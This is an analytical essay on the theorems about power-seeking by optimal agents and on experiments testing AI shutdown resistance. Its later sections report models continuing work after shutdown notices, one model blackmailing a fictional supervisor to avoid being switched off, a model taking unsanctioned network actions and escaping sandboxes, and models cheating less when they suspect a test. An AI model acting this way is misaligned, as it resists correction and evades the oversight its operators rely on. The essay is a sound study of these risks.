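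The second reply is better, and a defender can give it without abandoning counting altogether. The defender would count the differences that an agent values, as in the table above, and could argue that a system trained to do jobs for people will care more about which job gets done than about which sheep it counts. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about what training makes systems care about and doesn't follow from the diagram, so Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish the conclusion by itself.

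### What fixes the list of states

Several people had already made a similar complaint to Turner. They said his results depended on subjective modelling decisions, since what he drew as a single state might really be a million states that look alike to us. He used to agree, but later wrote a post explaining why he had changed his mind.

Turner argues that engineers fix the encoding when they build the agent, because they decide what it receives as input and what its outputs do. In Pac-Man, the input might be the game screen and the output a number that stands for a direction. The rules of the game then determine which screens can occur and which can follow which. The claim that being caught by the red ghost leads to five googolplex different end states is therefore a factual claim about the encoding, and anyone can check that it is false from the encoding and the rules, without running an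 agent. Turner accepted that if it were true, optimal agents would tend to run straight into the ghost.

The published Pac-Man example also depends on details of the environment. In Turner and colleagues' version, the "game over" screen shows the final positions, so being caught in a different corner leads to a different end state. The ghosts keep moving while the player is alive, so almost no screen except a "game over" screen can last forever. The corollary about shutdown requires other states where the agent could stay forever, and in this game most of those seem to be later deaths. The corollary therefore implies that most reward functions favour not dying *now*, which is weaker than saying that they favour staying alive.

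Another researcher accepted Turner's point about a finished agent but objected that somebody still chooses the interface. A designer could describe Pac-Man with just three states, which are the start, being caught, and living happily ever after. Dying and surviving would then each lead to only one end state, and the tendency would disappear. But he still expected most reasonable descriptions, with enough states for the agent to play well and few enough to be manageable, to lead to similar conclusions about power-seeking. Turner replied that the description doesn't have to be unique. To predict what real systems will do, people can start from how the world works, add their beliefs about which designs developers will use, and then consider which reward functions are likely for each design.

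Turner's reply works well for a program that plans over a coded list of states, but it is less helpful for a trained language model. It fixes the list of states, but someone applying the theorem also needs to know which differences between those states affect the system's preferences. A language model's input encoding separates any two texts that differ by a comma, but the model is unlikely to have a separate preference about each. Two systems with identical inputs could have preferences that distinguish three results of continuing, or thirty.

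### A log of past actions

A critic who posts as Ofer raised a harder case in a debate with Turner. Any environment can be given a log that records every action the agent has taken and affects nothing else. Two different sequences of actions then can't lead to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the states form a tree that branches evenly, and every branch is a relabelled copy of every other. If rewards are also independent and identically distributed across states, every state has the same POWER.

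In the four-outcome example, the agent decides whether to shut down and then presses one of three buttons. The buttons lead to A, B and C if the machine is on. If it is off, they do nothing, but the log still records which one the agent pressed. Off now counts as three end states, so only half the arrangements favour continuing. Ofer thought it made no sense that a passive record could stop the instrumental convergence thesis from applying.

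Turner agreed with the calculation but said the log changes which goals the modeller is counting. A goal about the world gives all three off states the same reward, regardless of the log, and continuing is still the better choice under three quarters of such goals. The tendency disappears only when rewards vary freely with the log, and most of the goals are then partly about having pressed particular buttons. Turner suggested trying to write a reward for Pac-Man's ordinary states that makes the best policy begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Such rewards provably exist, but they seem hard to specify. With a log it is easy, because the designer can reward any log that starts with those moves.

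He also called the log supernatural, since it keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent is blown up, which a security camera wouldn't do. In the example, a machine that is off presses no buttons, so there is only one off state and the figure goes back to three quarters. Ofer had already granted that where an agent can lose its influence over the world, POWER will generally go with keeping that influence. Ofer's objection therefore does little to weaken the shutdown result.

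Predictions about resources are harder to support if rewards can vary freely over histories. Suppose a rich agent and a poor one can each type one of ten words at every step. Each has a thousand possible three-word histories, so money doesn't give the rich agent more options. Confinement raises the same problem. A robot locked in a box can still move around, and each movement can leave the inside of the box in a different state. The robot has lost options only if we assume that its rewards depend on things outside the box.

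Such a log can also arise naturally. In a deterministic world where every step can be traced backwards, everything the agent has done can be worked out from the present state, except where two actions had the same effect. Turner later acknowledged that the tendency disappears in such a world if the agent observes all of it and its goals can depend on every detail. Ofer's remedy was to give more weight to goals with short descriptions, most of which would not depend on a tiny record of past actions. Turner thought something like this might serve as a first approximation, but pointed out that some simple goals do mention actions. Neither worked out the weighted count.

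Random goals can produce a tendency towards states with more options when some states offer more options than others, as in chess, where positions differ in how many legal moves they allow. When programmers made a chess program score positions at random, versions that looked further ahead still beat versions that looked less far. A branch with more continuations is more likely to contain a very high random score, so the program tends to choose positions that give it many moves, and those happen to be good positions in chess.

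### The chatbot

Ofer's other example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written. If the state includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window, the chatbot always has the same number of things it could write next. The tree of possible texts then branches evenly, and there is no kind of message that most goals favour. If the exchange ends when the window closes, driving the customer away leads to one ending, while keeping the customer talking leaves many possible texts, so most reward functions favour keeping the customer.

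Turner agreed that the first version has no tendency toward power-seeking. Ofer replied that a sufficiently capable chatbot might still write a message that tricked the customer into starting a program, and the program might take over most of the computers on the internet so that nothing could interfere with the customer's payments. Turner objected that Ofer had switched to a different model without saying so. If the state is only text, events in the world can't expand or reduce what the chatbot is able to write. And one reward function that makes a takeover worthwhile doesn't show that most do. The two had been picturing different states, because Ofer meant the state to include the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet.

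Engineers can settle part of this dispute by checking the software to see whether the chatbot goes on writing after the window closes. They can't find out in the same way whether a trained chatbot cares about the text, the payments or the customer. A chatbot that cares only about the text has no use for anyone's computers, but one that cares about the payments might find them useful.

Turner later analysed how much the result depends on what an agent's goal is about. In an invented example of this dependence, a machine's screen stays black if the machine shuts down at the start. Otherwise, the screen shows one of four colours in each of the next three seconds.

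| What the goal is about | Possibilities after continuing | Possibilities after shutdown | Share favouring continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last colour on the screen | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The whole sequence of colours | 64 | 1 | 98% |
| The sequence of button presses, including presses that do nothing | 64 | 64 | 50% |

Much therefore depends on Turner's claim that realistic goals are about the world. The claim is probably right for systems that developers reward for results. But developers also train systems to follow rules about actions, such as not lying to the user. A system that mostly cared about such rules would be closer to the last row than to the first two, although the rules developers choose are far from a random sample. Finding out which row fits a system requires studying its goals as well as its inputs.

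### Moves the agent can take back

Ofer also looked for ordinary environments, with no log, where the most powerful choice isn't the one that most goals favour. In one of them, a car drives down a one-way street through five positions. It can stop at any position for any length of time, but it can't go back, and the last position amounts to being shut down. The car has most POWER if it stays in the first position, since it can still reach all the others. But a far-sighted car does best to drive on in four fifths of the arrangements of rewards, because the highest reward is usually further along. The share is three quarters from the second position and two thirds from the third.

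Like the trade-school example, the car shows that optimal agents don't always seek POWER, but it doesn't contradict the published theorem. Turner and colleagues compare sets of long-run outcomes that have no states in common. Staying put and driving on don't meet that condition, because a car that stays can drive on later and end up in any of the same places. The corollary does apply, and it gives the right answer: only a fifth of the arrangements make the car finish in the last position. Ofer had counted about nineteen definitions that a reader had to get through before reaching the condition, and Turner conceded that the paper should have explained it more simply.

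The theorems can apply even in states where the agent has a reversible action. A robot that can move between rooms and come back still tends not to end up in an off state that it can't leave, because the corollary requires only that it could settle permanently somewhere else. But if going left and going right leave the robot with exactly the same options, the theorem can't predict which it will tend to do next.

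A less well-known result in the 2021 paper limits how much a reversible move can change POWER. If an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most the range of possible rewards multiplied by 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference can't exceed 0.01. Operators often stop a system and start it again. If such a pause always ends after one step, a far-sighted agent loses almost no POWER by accepting it. The theorem about shutdown assumes that shutdown is permanent, so its conclusion doesn't carry over to a stop that the system can expect to be brief.

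The paper's example of a room with a vase led to a similar dispute. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so would remove options. Ofer objected that swapping "broken" and "intact" turns every goal that favours preserving the vase into one that favours breaking it, so there must be equally many of each. Turner replied that he meant only that most agents wouldn't break it immediately, and they might well break it later.

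Both can be right, depending on how the state is described. Suppose a far-sighted robot is about to roll past the vase. If the state records only whether the vase is intact, breaking it now leads to one end state and leaving it alone makes one other possible. Half the arrangements favour each, which still counts as "most" in the theorem's sense. If the state also records where the pieces lie, and the robot could still knock the vase over from the far side, the three end states are pieces on this side, pieces on the far side and an intact vase. Two thirds of the arrangements now favour leaving the vase alone for the moment, and that majority comes from the choice to record where the pieces lie.

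### Loops and chance

Relabelling can turn a state where the agent stays forever into another such state, but it can't turn it into a loop. Suppose that continuing makes the agent alternate forever between A and B, with no way to stop in either. Continuing then leads to two states and shutting down to only one, but whether most arrangements of the rewards favour continuing still depends on the reward values, which the theorem was designed to avoid. Let the three rewards be 0.9, 0.8 and 0. If off has 0.9, the loop averages 0.4, and if off has 0.8, the loop averages 0.45. The agent continues only if off has 0, so two thirds of the arrangements favour shutdown. With rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, two thirds favour continuing.

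If continuing leads to A or B with equal probability, and the agent then stays there, the expected reward is again the average of the rewards at A and B. Relabeling the outcomes can't swap a certain result with a gamble.

Ofer used this point against the Pac-Man example. In a version where one ghost moves at random, a player who runs into a ghost gets one particular "game over" screen for certain, but a player who survives can't be certain of any particular final screen, because the ghost's position is part of it. None of the survivor's options is then a relabelled copy of immediate death, so neither the theorem nor its corollary applies.

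He concluded that the theorems are generally useless when chance is involved. This is a fair practical warning, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that irregular chance can make their condition hard to satisfy. But their definitions allow for chance, and the condition can hold if chance affects both branches alike. Suppose every end state in the four-outcome example, including off, has a faulty version that occurs one time in ten. A modeller can swap off with A, and off's faulty version with A's, so three quarters of the arrangements still favour continuing.

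The tendency may still exist when the theorem doesn't apply. In Gallow's model of random desires, uncertainty about the results of staying on weakened the bias towards continuing but didn't remove it. That finding depends on how desires are distributed, and the bias would shrink further if the results were less predictable. Real systems are likely to face this uncertainty often, because the result of shutdown is usually fairly clear and the result of staying on isn't.

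### Options the system can't find

A modeller can also count too many options by including some that the agent would never discover. Strictly speaking, any lottery player can pick next week's winning numbers, but nobody would say that the player has the power to win. Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix, using an environment with 10 to the power of 10 billion actions.

Suppose half the actions at the start lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. The right has more POWER because it has three end states and the left has two. If rewards are uniform and γ is close to 1, POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare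 actions. That agent has more practical power on the left, because it can reach only one end state on the right, which gives it a value of 1/2.

A proposed second version of POWER replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. By that measure, whether staying on gives a system more power depends on its skill. A system can copy itself to another server only if it can work out how, so the same deployment can meet the theorem's conditions for a stronger model but not for a weaker one. Information hidden from the agent is less of a problem, since Turner and Tadepalli don't assume full observability.

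### When the environment doesn't stay fixed

All these comparisons assume a fixed, finite list of states and actions, and a fixed rule for how actions lead from one state to the next. Someone applying them to an environment without these features must first redefine several things.

If the dynamics change, the same plan may lead to a different outcome. Operators who notice a system dodging a stop command will probably restrict it. A modeller can include the operators' response in the state, but must then recount the reachable outcomes. In the four-outcome example, suppose the operators always block B and C when the system dodges shutdown. A is then the only alternative to off, and the share that favours continuing drops from three quarters to a half.

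New options need a different fix. A reward function has no value for a state that wasn't on the list, so the modeller must add a rule for extending the system's goal. If the system discovers a fourth job and values it just as variably as the first three, the share rises to four fifths. If it cares only about its original jobs, the share stays the same.

The hardest case is an agent that is part of its own environment. A real system runs on a computer in the world it acts on, so someone has to specify how the running system values futures in which it is no longer running, and what counts as the agent continuing. If another copy will take over the same work, A, B and C may all still happen after this copy shuts down. An agent that cares only about those results would then lose nothing by stopping. Ofer and Turner both ran into this problem and set it aside.

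More options for an AI system don't have to mean fewer for people. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe in two halves, one for a person and one for an AI, where neither learns what happened in the other half until the end of time. If neither can affect the other half, the AI can keep all its options without taking any from the person. Real systems share computers, money and electricity with people, which makes conflict possible, but how much depends on what the system needs and how scarce that is.

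### A checklist for a real deployment

Suppose a company has an AI agent working overnight on its software, and an operator can stop it at any time. The table lists what someone would need to find out before using the theorems to predict whether the agent will resist being stopped. An answer in the last column means that the theorem, as it stands, gives no reason to expect resistance. The agent might still resist, and any prediction has to be based on something other than the theorem.

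| Question | The comparison carries over more easily if | It may fail if |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent still choose once it stops? | Nothing | It can pick between ways of stopping that it values differently |
| Which results of staying on does it value separately? | Several, such as finishing different tasks | It cares about only one, or treats them all alike |
| Are its goals about results or about conduct? | Mostly results | Mostly rules about how it should act |
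| How long does a stop last? | It is permanent | The operator reliably restarts the agent with its work intact |
| Do stopping and continuing lead to separate outcomes? | Yes, and the agent can't switch later | Both leave the same outcomes within reach |
| How predictable is each branch? | Chance affects both in a similar way | Stopping has a certain result and continuing is a gamble |
| Can the agent find the extra options? | It knows how to use them | They exist only on paper |
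| How will people respond if it resists? | Their response leaves its options open | They restrict it, or shut it down anyway |
| Can new options appear? | Its goals extend to them in a known way | Nobody knows how it would value them |
| What happens to its work if this copy stops? | The work stops too | Another copy or a person finishes it |
| Do its extra options cost people anything? | It needs things that people also need (relevant to disempowerment, not to shutdown) | It can keep them without taking anything from anyone |

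## What the behaviour of current AI systems adds

Researchers now have quite a few cases of shutdown resistance to explain, whereas Turner and colleagues had none in 2021. In experiments since 2025, language models have kept working after a shutdown notice, and one blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to switch it off.

These results resemble the theorems' conclusion, but a system can resist shutdown for many reasons. The theorems describe only one, that staying on leads to some result the system ranks above being off. Resistance alone doesn't show which reason applies, so evidence for this one has to come from when resistance appears, grows and stops.

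### What the mechanism predicts

If this mechanism explains why a system resists shutdown, the system should resist while pursuing unrelated goals. In the four-outcome example, any of the three jobs can make it worthwhile to continue. A system that resisted only while doing maths would not fit the mechanism well.

Resistance should also grow with the number of options at stake. Suppose a system values being off at 0.6, and its values for other outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that it values at least one of n other outcomes more than being off is 1 − 0.6^n, which is 40 per cent with one outcome, 78 per cent with three and 99 per cent with nine.

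A longer horizon should have a similar effect, because resisting shutdown usually brings a loss now and a gain later. Suppose avoiding shutdown immediately reduces an agent's reward by 0.5, and staying on is worth 0.1 more than being off at every later step. With discount factor γ, the later gain is worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ is 0.5 and 0.9 when γ is 0.9. Only the agent with the higher γ gains more than the 0.5 it loses, so only that agent avoids shutdown. Experimenters can't set γ in a language model, but they can change how far in the future the benefits of its work arrive.

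Finally, resistance should fade when shutdown wouldn't prevent anything the agent is trying to achieve. If the work is finished, or another copy will finish it, the agent gains nothing by staying on, and even a slight disadvantage to resisting is enough to make it comply. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would keep resisting.

### Other reasons to resist

A model's instructions may simply be ambiguous. If a user tells the model to solve ten problems and a notice then announces a shutdown after the third, the instructions don't make clear whether the user cares more about finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown.

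It may also be imitating what it has read. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model placed in a similar scene may continue it as those stories do.

The model may instead have a habit of finishing tasks. Developers train reasoning models on large numbers of automatically checked problems, and a model trained this way may act as if its work will always be graded. It could have this habit without ever comparing being on with being off.

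| Explanation | Clear instruction to put shutdown first | Shutdown comes after the task | More valued options, same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes, as in the theorems | Resistance stops if the system gives obedience enough weight | Stops, unless other valued options remain | Grows |
| Ambiguous instructions | Stops | Stops | No change |
| Imitation | Depends on how the scene reads | May continue | No change unless the scene changes |
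| Habit of finishing tasks | Weakens or stops | Stops | No change |
| Survival valued for itself | May continue | Continues | No change |

Most experiments so far have changed the instructions or the timing, where several explanations predict much the same thing.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the Palisade study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

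The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt also included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the current task, but fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

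Ambiguity explains the results for GPT-5 and o3 fairly well, since one added instruction removed nearly all the resistance. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain that way, because the model still resisted two times in three when told to allow shutdown even at the expense of the task, which isn't a very ambiguous instruction. A strong tendency to finish tasks would explain this, but so would a process of comparing outcomes that gave the task more weight than any instruction short of an absolute one.

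The fact that the most capable models resisted most may also matter. Turner and Tadepalli expected stronger systems to show more power-seeking because better training makes a system more retargetable. But those models have probably also had the most training on problems with checkable answers, which would strengthen a habit of finishing tasks.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to generalise from the study. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single task, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions weaken the effect further. The point about one model holds only when the prompt asked for compliance. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. His point about the single task is stronger, because solving maths problems can't show whether resistance appears across unrelated goals. He accepts that some systems resist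 shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too, but he doesn't think we can infer much from this about systems whose actions would lead to a catastrophe.

### What clearer instructions changed

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the Palisade environment to find out why models resisted shutdown. They ran 1,000 episodes per condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if its next action let the shutdown go ahead.

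| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice in the middle of the task | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

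On this measure, a model that tried to hand in its answers early counted as not complying, so the 93 per cent that did not comply in the basic condition were not all trying to block the shutdown. Because Palisade counted only successful resistance, the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

The team then gave the clarified instructions to o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, both with and without the warning about replacement. In 500 samples, neither model tried to avoid shutdown. Both also complied every time shutdown came after the task. Palisade's clarified prompts had not fully eliminated resistance, and when the DeepMind team tried them in its own environment, they were also less effective than the team's prompts.

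Finding no resistance in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the team say a larger sample might include a few cases. They don't claim that their wording would work in other environments.

Their experiments are the strongest evidence against the idea that the models value survival as an end in itself. A model that did should have resisted after finishing its work, or at least when it learned that it was about to be wiped. The results also count against simple imitation of stories, since a machine in a story would be especially likely to fight back when facing deletion and replacement.

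The team attribute the non-compliance to ambiguity. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning would mention needing to complete its main task, or at least not to lose its progress. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. An automated judge found this in 33 per cent of the non-compliant episodes in the basic condition and in 89 per cent, or about 142 out of 160, when the prompt had announced the notice beforehand. The team see more sign of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of models pursuing their own agenda, though they allow that the noise might hide a mild preference for self-preservation.

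The theorems' mechanism also fits most of these results. Models resisted shutdown in the middle of a task but not afterwards, as the mechanism predicts, since shutdown could then no longer stop them from achieving what they were trying to achieve. A habit of finishing tasks would lead to the same pattern.

### When a request changes the comparison

A system that compares outcomes can have good reasons to obey a clear instruction, so full compliance is not necessarily evidence against the mechanism. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it on command because the request changes its preference.

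A request to stop can also give an AI system information about the risk of continuing. In an invented example, an agent values being off at 0, a normal result of continuing at 10 and a disaster at −200. If it puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, it continues, because the expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9. An urgent request to stop might raise its estimate to 10 per cent. Continuing is then worth 9 − 20 = −11, so the agent shuts down even if it places no special value on obedience. Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about human preferences will also rank honouring a request above ignoring it.

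So the DeepMind results show that instructions can outweigh whatever makes models resist. They can't show whether that thing was a comparison of outcomes.

### Is finishing a task already instrumental convergence?

A commenter on the DeepMind post thought its authors had misunderstood why the behaviour matters. In the commenter's view, instrumental convergence explained the behaviour without a survival drive. The model had inferred that shutdown would interfere with its goal, and clear instructions stopped it only because current models prioritise following instructions over such goals. Developers can't list every harmful but useful action in a prompt, and the commenter expected this kind of reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

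One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the particular task the model has been given. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. The researcher thought that narrow convergence and instruction-following explained all the data, and that the experiment was no evidence for general convergence, though it might exist as well.

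The commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that a means is convergent because it helps with many tasks in many circumstances. A model that works out that a means helps with one task would then only have to think harder to see that it helps with others.

The theorems support the commenter on one point, since an optimal agent in them also avoids shutdown purely because of what it can achieve by staying on. But the theorems are about how many of the possible goals lead to such behaviour, while a prompt that assigns one task supplies a single goal, which ends when the task does. To conclude that a system generally resists human control, we would need evidence that it has goals that outlast its instructions. The commenter's argument is strong if the system has such goals, but the experiments on maths problems don't show whether it does.

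### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", as Thorstad describes it, the company gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic found at least some willingness to engage in harmful behaviour among models from every major provider it tested, when the models had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. In its report, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints in part as material for a survey, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real deployments at the time.

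This study tests whether a threat of shutdown can lead a model to harm someone, which the maths problems could not test. The strategic reasoning fits the theorems' mechanism better than it fits ambiguity alone. Imitation is a more serious rival explanation here, because a secret affair, a deadline and a machine with access to the evidence make a familiar plot. A model trained on many such stories could produce the strategic reasoning as well as the blackmail threat. Finding the behaviour in models from several companies doesn't rule out imitation, because those models learn from much of the same text.

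### Agents that can make the game longer

A much simpler experiment comes closer to the theorems. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small reinforcement-learning agents to collect coins on a grid. The game ends after a fixed number of moves, but stepping on a certain square makes it last longer. In one of Thorstad's examples of this game, it lasts two moves, or five if the agent steps on the square.

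Standard agents often learn to extend the game because they can then collect more coins. They have not learned from stories about survival and have no conflicting instructions, so neither imitation nor ambiguity can explain this behaviour. Ordinary training can therefore produce an agent that delays its own end to collect more reward.

Cullen and colleagues then changed the reward so that agents would have no preference between long and short games. These agents learned to pick a length roughly at random and collected nearly as many coins as that length allowed. Thorstad objects that choosing at random makes the agents less useful. If a long game yields two coins and a short one yields one, an agent that chooses between them at random averages 1.5 coins, while one that always extends the game gets 2. The loss can grow without limit if longer games offer ever more coins.

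Changing the reward used in training removed the agents' tendency to prolong the game, even though the grid and the available coins stayed the same. This supports the critics who said that we can't predict behaviour by counting options unless we also know what training does. But the setting is almost as simple as the environments in the theorems, so these agents are weak evidence of how language models choose.

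### Gaining access without permission

Instrumental convergence is about resources as well as shutdown, and tests of cybersecurity skills have produced some evidence about resources. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The evaluators had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs (21 per cent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

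In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

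The model sought access because access would help with its assigned task. This could be narrow instrumental convergence or a habit of finishing tasks, and we can't tell which from these runs. Persisting at a hopeless task would suggest habit, and AISI has described a model that kept trying to cheat on a test that an error had made impossible. But that model may not have known the test was impossible, so it could still have seemed worthwhile to keep trying.

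After such incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low".

The newest results are more encouraging. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November, less likely to leave its sandbox, a closed-off environment, in controlled tests.

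This finding counts slightly against the view that power-seeking rises steadily with ability, since Anthropic also found that the model was better at discovering software flaws.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI already disagreed in October about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement might have come from better training, or from the models detecting that they were in a test.

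### Models that suspect a test

AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of AISI's pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of episodes. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was, or how often the thought changed what it did.

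Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that. In its audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the awareness connects to a concrete action. The shares for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

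A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The author spent a couple of days on the work and calls all of these results very tentative.

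A low rate of out-of-bounds behaviour in tests means little until someone measures how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators measure an overall rate of 3 per cent in a model that never goes out of bounds when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43 per cent of scenarios, its rate in the others is 0.03/0.57, or about 5 per cent. If it suspects one in 96 per cent of scenarios, its rate in the others is 0.03/0.04, or 75 per cent. Neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 3 per cent is made up and a model that suspects a test may behave no differently.

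Suspicion can also lead to worse behaviour, as when Gemini took the shutdown notice for a puzzle or Mythos 5 decided that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believes the situation is a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 had poor grounds for its belief.

### Changing the options and nothing else

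A better test of the theorems would vary how much a model loses by shutting down while keeping its instructions fixed. In one version, the experimenters would start every session with the same prompt, giving the model a short task and telling it that the operator may end the session at any time. After the model finished the task, a status page would show zero, one, three or nine other projects it could work on if the session continued. Nobody would ask it to do any of them. The model would then receive a shutdown notice, and the experimenters would record whether it complied at once.

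Researchers would first need to find out which projects the model values, by having it choose between two options at a time in separate sessions, with stopping among the options. Otherwise nine projects might count as one. They would also repeat the test with unrelated kinds of work and vary how soon the projects produce results. In another condition, the model would read on the status page that another copy of it will do all the projects anyway.

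| Explanation | No projects | Nine valued projects | Nine projects that another copy will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes | Complies | Resists more often | Complies, if it cares only that they get done |
| Ambiguous instructions | Same rate in all three | Same rate | Same rate |
| Habit of finishing the assigned task | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Imitation | Same rate, if the scenes read alike | Same rate | Same rate |

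If the prompt gives shutdown priority over everything else, every model may comply every time, and the experiment couldn't show whether the number of projects matters. A prompt like the one in the DeepMind condition with 84 per cent compliance would leave room for resistance to rise or fall. With 1,000 episodes per condition, a rise in resistance from 16 to 22 per cent would be more than three standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Models' suspicion that they are being tested would distort the comparison less than usual, since every condition would look equally artificial, but the experimenters should still check that suspicion doesn't rise with the number of projects.

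Current models may have no goals beyond the tasks they are given. If so, they would comply with shutdown whatever the status page offered, which would suggest that their resistance is limited to assigned tasks. Researchers could go further by training goals into 24 copies of the model, each ranking "off" and three projects in a different order. The copies would form an actual orbit. If they choose by their rankings, 6 will shut down and 18 will carry on. If training has also taught them to obey shutdown regardless of what they would lose, all 24 will stop. This would test whether the mechanism works in a language model, but the experimenters would have set the equal weights themselves, so the result couldn't show how often ordinary training produces each ranking.

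Of the studies described here, Google DeepMind's comes closest to this design. The team moved the shutdown from the middle of the task to the end, which reduced what the model stood to lose without changing its original instructions, and compliance rose from 7 to 100 per cent. But this also removed the unfinished task and the conflict between the instructions. The warning about being wiped and replaced raised the stakes without changing the model's priorities, and compliance stayed at 100 per cent. But a model concerned only with its maths problems would have lost nothing it cared about, and the warning came with an instruction strong enough to hide a moderate effect. Adding optional projects after the model has submitted its answers would avoid both problems, and the environment for this already exists.
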